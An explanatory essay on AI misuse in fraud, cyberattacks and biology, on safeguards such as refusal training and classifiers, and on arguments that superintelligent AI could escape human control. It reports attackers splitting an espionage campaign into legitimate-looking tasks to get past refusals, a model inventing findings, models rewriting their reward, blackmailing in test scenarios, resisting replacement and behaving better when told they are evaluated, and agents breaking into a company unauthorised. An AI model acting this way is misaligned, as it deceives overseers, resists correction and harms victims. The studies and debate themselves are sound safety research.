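In an invented example, people attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year and 1% of the attempts succeed, so there are 10 successful frauds. If AI doubles the success rate to 2%, there are 20. If AI also makes the fraud so easy that attempts triple, there are 60. If each one causes a $5,000 loss, the yearly damage grows from $50,000 to $300,000.

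Tripling the number of attempts at the original success rate would have produced 30 frauds, more than the 20 from doubling the success rate. Wider access can therefore matter as much as greater skill. It lets people who previously lacked the skill or patience make an attempt, and it lets experienced criminals try more often because each attempt takes less effort.

In practice the three numbers affect one another. Newcomers may be less skilled, and if the 2,000 extra attempts succeed only 1% of the time, the total is 40 successful frauds rather than 60. A bank that sees the same trick 3,000 times is also more likely to learn to recognise it.

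Multiplication also gives a score of zero if any factor is zero, a problem discussed in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of accounts that Anthropic banned. A person who has built working malware but has no known victim would score zero, although the company badly wants to find him. The study therefore adds together separate scores for the person, the model's contribution and the impact. The total ranks accounts by how much attention they deserve and does not predict damage.

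Expected harm can also be high when nothing has happened yet. If people made 10 attempts a year at an attack that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and would kill 100,000 people, the expected harm would be 1,000 deaths a year. Yet in about 99 years out of 100, nobody would die. If AI doubled the chance of success, expected deaths would rise to 2,000 a year, but the record of attacks would probably look the same. For harms like this, researchers have to measure directly how much AI helps attackers, because attack statistics would take too long to show it.

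### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud has the most victims and the least information about how much AI helps the perpetrators. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from Americans who have lost money online, counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. That was about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints IC3 received and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

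AARP, an organisation for older Americans, gives cloned voices in "family in distress" calls and fake videos in investment schemes as examples. Older adults lost $352 million of the total.

The count depends on whether victims noticed that AI was used. The true figure is probably higher, because a cloned voice works when the victim thinks it is real, and hardly anyone can tell whether a model wrote an email. But some complaints may mention AI when it made no difference to the fraud, such as when a scammer promised profits from an "AI trading system" that did not exist.

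The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is about seven times the FBI's figure. The group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total, so the group probably assumed that victims of AI-enabled fraud report it as rarely as other victims do. If so, its estimate adjusts for underreporting in general but adds no new evidence about AI.

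These figures don't show how many victims would have lost their money to an ordinary scam. The average loss for complaints that mentioned AI was about $40,000, hardly more than the average for cyber-enabled fraud in general. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives about 453,000 complaints and $17.7 billion in losses for such fraud, an average of about $39,000. The average for all complaints was lower, at about $21,000, but that group includes many things besides fraud.

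If AI makes fraud worse, it probably does so by increasing the number of attempts or the share that succeed. Complaints to the FBI contain little information about either, because few people report a scam that did not fool them.

Even a small amount of help from AI could make impersonation scams much more costly, because losses are already large. IC3 recorded losses of $3 billion in 2025 from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague, lawyer or supplier to redirect a payment. Impersonation of government officials accounted for another $797.9 million. If AI raised the success rate of business email compromise by a tenth and nothing else changed, victims would lose an extra $300 million a year.

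Defences that act later in a fraud work no matter how the criminal wrote the message. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, an FBI team asks the banks involved to freeze the money. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the team handled 3,900 such incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal, or 58%. A city government in Oregon recovered a transfer of over $6 million this way. The FBI had already reported the receiving account after an earlier fraud, so the receiving bank questioned the payment.

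But the frozen money amounts to only about 3% of all the losses IC3 recorded, and the procedure requires victims to know that they have been cheated. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% did not know it was a scam.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence about cyberattacks is better because companies can see what attackers ask their models to do. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, a tool that lets its model run commands on a computer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

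The human operators chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as when to move from searching a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, including looking for weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could in principle supervise 24 such operations, so the main effect of using Claude was on how many attacks could be attempted.

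Claude also made the attackers' work harder at times, because they had to check its results. It often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. The group relied overwhelmingly on free, open-source security tools, so Claude supplied labour but very few new means of attack.

This account comes from Anthropic, the only company that could see the conversations. Anthropic has an interest in appearing vigilant and perhaps in making its model look powerful, and outsiders cannot verify the 80–90% estimate. The number of confirmed intrusions is a more modest claim and easier to believe.

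By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every class of attacker it investigated, including criminals and lone individuals, worked in the same way. A suspected Russian espionage group had set up AI agents to modify its malware automatically whenever a security product detected it. Criminals who broke into a business software company went from first access to large-scale theft within hours. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what most attackers do.

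Guru and colleagues studied a broader sample of 832 banned accounts from March 2025 to March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. A user's technical skill was only weakly related to the other parts of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one), which suggests that dangerous use no longer requires much expertise.

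The trend is somewhat uncertain. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and they could include only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 users, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which was the strongest sign of a high-risk user.

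Controlled tests avoid these selection problems but are less realistic. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and, by its estimate, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

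A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of progress by itself, because two equally capable models with success rates near 50% would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of progress.

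Both networks were easier to attack than most real ones because the model started with access, nobody was defending them, and setting off a security alert had no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small and weakly defended company systems, but cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Defenders could make these attacks much less likely to succeed. Suppose they had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each of the 32 steps. About 19% of attacks would go undetected to the end (0.95³²), so a model that succeeds 60% of the time without defenders would succeed about 12% of the time with them. Real defences vary enormously, and an attacker who doesn't care which company he robs can look for one with hardly any.

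### Biology

AISI has found that frontier models far outperform people with biology doctorates on written tests of the subject. But making a biological weapon also requires difficult hands-on work, and a model's correct answers may not be enough to teach someone how to do it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one, with 77 people, could also use AI. That group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, both groups worked on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks,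 and the people who assessed the results did not know which group had produced each result.

Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is too small to be meaningful, so this result alone is not evidence that the models helped novices complete the tasks.

The trial doesn't show that AI was useless either, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI.

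The team also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing success by about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison because the team designed it after the trial.

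Other results also suggest a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of the AI group kept cells alive and growing, against 55.3% of the internet group. This partial progress matters because someone who gets further before failing might succeed with more time.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more. Participants who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at the cell task.

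The trial ended in August 2025, so its results are limited evidence about later models. Two of the newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants only in the last weeks. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and specialised biology tools released since then make fewer such errors. People may also have become better at getting useful answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". A new trial with 2026 models would be valuable, with an easier final task or many more participants so that it could detect a moderate effect.

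In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, avoid attention or combine the tasks into one project. AI may help a real novice with some of these obstacles. The trial also did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who are better at recognising a wrong answer and so might gain more from a model.

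The American broadcaster WDBO reports that in one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, someone had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Nobody knows how many others have tried, so the first part of the formula can't be estimated reliably.

### Refusals, classifiers and restricted access

AI companies try to stop misuse early, before the model has given any help. The most familiar method is *refusal training*, a form of fine-tuning that uses a relatively small set of examples. Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that these can be sample conversations, or the model's own answers as evaluated by a human or an AI reviewer. If the examples include harmful requests and the training rewards answers that decline them, the model becomes more likely to decline similar requests.

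The result is a strong tendency rather than a fixed rule, and the model can judge a request only by the information it has. The GTG-1002 operators posed as security professionals and divided their attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude would presumably have refused if asked openly to attack a government agency. In one of the state surveillance cases that Anthropic describes, Claude refused a request and then complied when the user tried again.

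*Classifiers* are separate models that check the conversation for particular kinds of harm. An input classifier checks the user's request before the main model answers it. An output classifier checks the answer and can block it before the user receives it, which helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a dangerous answer. Because developers train classifiers separately, a false story that gets the main model to comply will not necessarily work on the classifiers.

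The main difficulty for classifiers that block malicious requests is that such requests are rare. If 1,000 of a million questions about computer security were malicious, a classifier that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would block 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones. About 95% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. The company could make the classifier less sensitive, but then more malicious requests would get through.

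This problem is worse in cybersecurity, because defenders look for the same weaknesses as attackers and often use the same words. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic separates requests into two groups. On its most capable models, it automatically blocks activity it prohibits for everyone, such as developing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay). For risky work that defenders also need to do, a verification programme lets security professionals keep using the models.

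A classifier that checks requests one at a time can miss a harmful project made up of ordinary requests. Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002 because the activity was so sustained. To find such patterns, the company has to monitor what its users do, which reduces their privacy.

*Restricted access* limits who can use a capability. In a staged release, a company first tests a new model itself, then gives it to a small group it trusts, and opens it to others only when it has suitable safeguards. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, lets the company study what its most capable model could do in an attack before releasing it to the wider public. Defenders with early access can also find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

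The advantage does not last long. AISI estimates that the best open-weight model is four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities, and nobody can restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded. Restrictions also depend on customers keeping their access secure. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

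In the hypothetical fraud example from earlier, these safeguards most affect newcomers who could not act without AI. AI had doubled the success rate from 1% to 2% and tripled the number of attempts from 1,000 to 3,000, for a total of 60 frauds. If safeguards now keep 90% of would-be users from getting any help, 100 of the original 1,000 fraudsters still have AI and commit 2 frauds, while the other 900 go back to their old methods and commit 9. Of the 2,000 newcomers, 1,800 give up and the other 200 commit 4 frauds. The total falls from 60 to 15.

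Ten of those 15 would have happened without AI. Safeguards on models can remove most of the uplift but can't reduce the harm that existed before, and they affect people who depend on the model much more than people who have alternatives. Rescorla considers them "modestly effective" for models that run on a company's own computers. Because sophisticated users can turn to open models, he concludes that policy also has to deal with the consequences of misuse. Freezing stolen money and promptly repairing software, for example, work even against attackers who never used a commercial model.

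### Does AI add much to existing tools?

Critics of AI restrictions often argue that AI adds little to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and free hacking tools, so refusals and access rules inconvenience honest users and prevent hardly any harm. This *marginal-risk objection* is sound in principle, since a crime that would have happened anyway is no reason to restrict AI. Whether it is correct depends on how much AI actually adds, which differs between biology, cyberattacks and fraud.

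The objection is strongest in biology. The trial by Hong and colleagues made the comparison the objection calls for, between AI and the internet, and found no significant difference in how many novices finished. But it did not rule out a meaningful effect, and if a successful attack could kill a very large number of people, even the central estimate of 1.4 would matter. The trial gives good reason to doubt confident claims that mid-2025 models could turn a novice into a weapons maker, but it does not justify releasing much better models without safeguards.

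The objection is weaker in cybersecurity, because attackers need people who can use the tools as well as the tools themselves. GTG-1002 seems at first to support the objection, since the group used tools that anyone could already download for free. But an attack that would take an expert 20 hours is much cheaper if a model can do most of the work than if the attacker must hire the expert.

A state intelligence service can afford to hire more hackers, so AI may have saved GTG-1002 money without letting it do anything new. For a lone criminal who can't hire a team, the same model could provide most of the ability to attack. The spread of these methods to individuals is therefore more worrying than the original campaign. It is still unclear how often such attackers succeed against organisations with competent defences.

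Neither side has good evidence about fraud. The losses in complaints that mention AI are large, but those victims might also have fallen for a human caller. Banks and telephone companies could do much to settle this, because they see both failed and successful attempts. If they recorded how many calls used cloned voices, how many came from ordinary impostors, and how often each kind led to a loss, researchers could estimate the number of attempts separately from the success rate.

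The objection can also mislead when companies apply it to one model at a time. If each of five successive models raised an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the model before it, every developer could truthfully say its model added little to what was already available. Together, though, the five models would have multiplied the chance by about 2.5 (1.2⁵). A company deciding whether to restrict a new model can reasonably compare it with current rivals, but researchers measuring how much AI has changed the danger overall need to compare it with the tools people had before any of these models existed.

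## How a superintelligent system could escape human control

Privacy violations and malicious use already happen, so researchers can study real cases. Nobody has built a superintelligent system, and the concern about losing control of one is based on an argument about what it would do.

### The argument in five premises

Philosophers and computer scientists have developed the argument over about sixty years. These are its main premises, with the people most closely associated with each:

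1. People can build AI systems far beyond human ability. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design even better machines.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the aims their developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, defend this claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
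3. Most aims make resources and continued operation useful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012.
4. Such a system could defeat attempts to correct it. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that it might hide its aims until nobody could stop it.
5. The result could be permanent. This is also in Bostrom's book, and it follows fairly naturally from the fourth premise, since people who could not stop the system would also struggle to take control back.

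The third premise is mainly conceptual, because it concerns what would help an agent reach its goals. The first, second and fourth are empirical, because they depend on what engineers can build, what training produces and how well defences work. The fifth is partly conceptual and partly empirical, because a rival system or luck might restore human control.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines a longer version of this argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith adds that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that misaligned ones will be easier to build than aligned ones but will still look attractive to use.

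The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 33% (0.8⁵). A critic therefore has to attack only one premise, but making it somewhat doubtful isn't enough, because a 33% chance of permanently losing control would still be alarming.

### Growth in ability

Good's idea is now called *recursive self-improvement*. An AI system helps build a more capable successor, which helps build the next one. Whether this leads to superintelligence depends on how much each improvement contributes to the one after it. Suppose the first generation gains 10 points on some scale of ability. If every later generation gains 80% as much as the previous one, the total gain never exceeds 50 points, but at 120% it grows without limit. Good's reasoning doesn't settle which case is realistic, because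 later improvements may be harder to find and researchers still need computers and time to test them.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

Claude leading 26% of the work doesn't by itself make research much faster. If Claude did its share instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. AI could also speed up the work that people still lead, but the tasks that remain slow will limit the overall gain.

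METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer measure the newest models reliably.

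Forecasts based on this trend depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over the whole period since 2019. A 12-hour horizon that doubled every seven months would reach about 130 hours, or three working weeks, after two more years. If it doubled every 89 days, it would reach about 3,500 hours, nearly two years of full-time work.

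Neither figure indicates superintelligence. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a system that fails half the time needs supervision. But the trend is good evidence that the range of work AI can do is growing quickly, with no sign yet of a ceiling at human level.

The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He may be right, since their success at tasks with clear answers could hide a lack of understanding that further training won't fix.

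The best reply to LeCun's objection is that the first premise doesn't require a language model. If another design is necessary, the danger may come later, but the rest of the argument applies to that design too. The objection is therefore mainly about timing, unless LeCun can show that no design would work. Language models may also help researchers find a design that works, even if they can never become superintelligent.

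### Aims that training did not intend

Training can give a system the wrong aims in two ways. One is *reward misspecification*, in which developers reward something slightly different from what they want. Thorstad describes researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go. The system stood the red brick on its end and let it fall.

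The other is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the reward is correct but the system learns an unintended aim that still produces the intended behaviour during training. The coin-collecting agent described earlier is one example. Another agent had to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final aim. If it is right, a system could understand human values perfectly well without sharing them, so greater intelligence wouldn't guarantee good aims. The thesis is only about what is possible and doesn't show that training will produce bad aims.

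Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misalignment but doubts that it will be severe enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but quite harmless. A catastrophic system would have to care far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or so much about something else that it outweighed everything people value. Thorstad notes that the known examples of misalignment are far less severe than this and that many involve very simple systems.

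Language models also understand instructions much better than those systems did. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and explained why this would be wrong.

GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that the model knew what people want, but weaker evidence about how it would act. Training rewards models for giving acceptable answers, and a model could learn to give them without acting on the same values when it uses tools. Correcting bad behaviour has a similar weakness. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), seeking power often produces useful results that earn rewards, so punishing it when people notice could teach a system to do it more discreetly.

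Experiments offer some support for this worry. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, discuss a 2024 study by Carson Denison and others, who trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat in. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward without being trained to. They did so in fewer than 1% of attempts, but further training to discourage cheating did not eliminate the behavior. Developers would not normally train a model on such a series, so the study is better evidence that cheating can spread from minor cases to serious ones than evidence that it usually does.

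### Instrumental convergence

LeCun has also argued that machines would have no wish to preserve themselves unless people built one in. Under the third premise, machines could try to preserve themselves without such a wish, because staying in operation helps with other aims. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Bostrom used the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that agents with very different final aims would find the same things useful, such as resources, information and protection from having their aims changed.

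In a simple model, switching an agent off leads to one outcome, while continuing to run lets it choose among nine others. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's aims might treat each of the ten outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite. On that assumption, continuing to run is best for 90% of possible aims.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out a much more general version. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. Tarsney also assumes that the agent's values are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent goal in this setting, but that knowing this often won't help predict what an agent will do. For example, if one option offers more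 money and another offers more information, neither gives more power in every respect, so the choice depends on the agent's aims.

Instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behavior of an agent that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because an option that lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good as every other option, whatever its aims are. The idea is therefore most informative about the systems that would be most dangerous.

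But developers do not choose aims at random. In the simple model, a company that trained its agent to accept being switched off would have found one of the 10% of aims that favour doing so. The 90% figure reflects the observer's ignorance and is not a prediction of what training will produce. If the third premise is true, bad aims are more dangerous, but the argument still needs the second premise to establish that systems will have them.

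Thorstad also objects that agents don't always pursue what is useful to them. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument depends on agents pursuing power so far that humanity permanently loses its own, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

Suppose an agent values outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1 and can get 0.6 by cooperating with people. Trying to take control would get it 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. If the agent cared about people enough that a successful takeover was worth only 0.5 to it, it would not try even if it were certain to succeed.

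Thorstad is therefore right that whether the agent rebels depends on what else it values. But the example also gives a reason not to be reassured by the good behaviour of present systems. An agent with the first set of values would cooperate if rebellion had a 5% chance of success and rebel if the chance was 95%, without any change in its aims.

### Experiments on self-preservation

If instrumental convergence applies to language models, they might resist being replaced. The best-known test is Anthropic's 2025 study of what it calls *agentic misalignment*. The researchers gave 16 models the role of an assistant with a goal in a fictional organisation. In one scenario, a model found emails revealing an employee's affair and used them to blackmail him.

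The study shows that models can choose a harmful action nobody asked for, but it does not measure how often they would in ordinary use. As Uuk and colleagues point out, the researchers designed the scenarios so that harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal. The explanations some models produced also referred to the organisation's interests rather than the models' own survival.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) used a less dramatic test. They gave models the benchmark scores of two AI systems, an old one already in use and a new one that was up to five percentage points better on average, and asked whether to replace the old system. Each model answered twice, once as the old system and once as the new one, with the same scores both times.

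Replacing a system takes time and money, so keeping the old one can be sensible. But a model that bases its answer only on the scores and costs should give the same answer whether it plays the old system or the new one. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old one, but replacing it when it played the new one.

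Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40%. A version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast had the highest rate, at 77.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%. The models often cited switching costs as a reason to keep the old system, then dismissed the same costs in the other role. They were most inconsistent when the new system was less than two points better.

A model that answered at random would have a rate of 25%, so the lower figures don't mean much by themselves. But a random model would argue against its own role both times just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found this opposite reversal extremely rare. They also asked models to judge the two systems as an outsider. Models mostly gave the same answers in the role of the new system as they did as an outsider. In the most biased models, this was not true of answers in the role of the old system, so the inconsistency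 came mainly from resisting replacement.

The team then added a statement to the instructions of two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. The table gives the self-preservation rate for each.

| Added statement | Direct version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The model is honest, helpful and harmless | 77.4% | 35.3% |
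| A competitor will answer the same question | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| The company's interests come before the model's own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

A plain instruction to accept replacement had the largest effect, although the direct version still favoured itself in almost a third of scenarios. The reasoning version favoured itself less often when told that it was being evaluated, which is more worrying because it suggests that a test can make a model look safer than it is. However, the evidence for this is weak, because the fall was smaller than the standard deviation of about 15 points between runs without any added statement.

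A low rate doesn't always show good judgment either. In tests with real benchmark results and product names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every rival, including some with lower scores. This may be the safer mistake, but a company that relied on its advice would sometimes install a worse system.

These models only gave advice, and none of them could prevent its replacement. Giving a biased recommendation falls far short of resisting people who have decided to switch a system off.

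### Do the tests measure aims or prompts?

A model that plays the part of a system facing replacement may just be doing what its instructions imply. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make this objection to research on *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues misaligned aims. They work at Britain's AI Security Institute, which suggests they take the danger seriously.

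They compare the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Early reports were exciting. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretations. In the famous story of GPT-4 tricking a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser for the model.

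They also argue that a frightening story can make ordinary confusion look like rebellion. If researchers tell a model to finish some maths problems no matter what and also to shut itself down, it has to disobey one of the instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way, but nobody would call it dangerous. They say that blackmail in a fictional office doesn't reveal a model's real aims, just as playing a gangster doesn't show that an actor is violent.

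This is a strong objection to claims that current models have stable, hidden aims of their own. Migliarini and colleagues answer part of it by using control conditions and counting every scenario instead of picking striking examples. They didn't rule out role-play, though, because their instructions told the model which system it was. They acknowledge that their measure captures what models choose but not why.

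Even if an agent is only role-playing, it can do harm. An agent with access to a company's email could send a real blackmail message while playing the part of a cornered employee, and the victim would suffer whether or not the agent had lasting aims. The cause of the behaviour still matters for predicting it. Developers can look for particular instructions that cause it and remove them, but aims acquired in training could produce it in situations that nobody thought to test.

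Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and would apply outside the experiment. They rated six properties as "weakly plausible", including self-preservation, strategic deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward). They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible".

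These ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not estimates of probability. The six researchers found no strong evidence for any of the properties, even though three of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. However, the studies tested models released up to mid-2025, and several of the properties seem to be increasing.

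### Could people still correct it?

Bad aims become catastrophic only if the system can overcome the people who want to correct it. Arvind Narayanan, who helped to identify people in the anonymous Netflix ratings described earlier, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor dispute that it could in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it works well.

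Narayanan and Kapoor's central point is that ability is different from power. A brilliant system can do little without money, access and permission, and people can decide how much of each to give it. A system that took instructions too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone let it run a factory. They therefore trust monitoring systems and limiting what they may do more than trying to give them perfect aims.

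Uuk and colleagues agree that control doesn't strictly require alignment, since safety measures might contain a misaligned system. These measures don't have to be perfect if they make rebellion unattractive. In the earlier example, they would only need to keep the agent's chance of success below 60%.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the companies that build AI adopt it much faster than everyone else. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new system that the developer uses for research within weeks. A system's good record in minor jobs is also less reassuring if it has a reason to behave well until it is powerful. Requiring permission doesn't reliably restrain AI systems either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had authorised it.

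The direct evidence on this premise is thin. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of whether models can copy themselves to other computers on their own. One reported evidence that they could, and the other concluded that they fell short. Neither tested whether a model could keep copies running for long against realistic obstacles. Claude Mythos Preview showed considerable skill in the simulated attacks described earlier, but only against undefended networks.

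The fourth premise is therefore doubtful for present systems. It is more plausible for superintelligent ones, because they would by definition be far better than people at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses in software. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is more convincing if progress is gradual enough for defences to improve too than if AI speeds up AI research.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

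In most versions of the argument, catastrophe happens quickly. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligent system whose only aim is to make paperclips kills all humans because they might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this a *decisive* path and contrasts it with an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

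Kasirzadeh imagines a catastrophe in 2040 that no single AI system planned and that didn't require superintelligence. By then, AI-generated propaganda has made it hard to know what is true, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, automation has caused mass unemployment, and criminals can get into important networks through badly protected household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

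Such a scenario is more plausible than it seems because one failure can cause another. Suppose that power, banking, communications, food supply and policing each have a 1% chance of serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of all five in the same year is one in ten billion. If each failure has a 50% chance of causing the next, the chance rises to roughly 1 in 330. A society can therefore become much more fragile even if each service is no more likely to fail on its own.

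One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and gives COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a local problem can become global. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why people could never recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes *catastrophic* risks, such as the deaths of several million people, from *existential* ones, which would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Kasirzadeh's scenario is clearly catastrophic, but the case that it would be existential is weaker.

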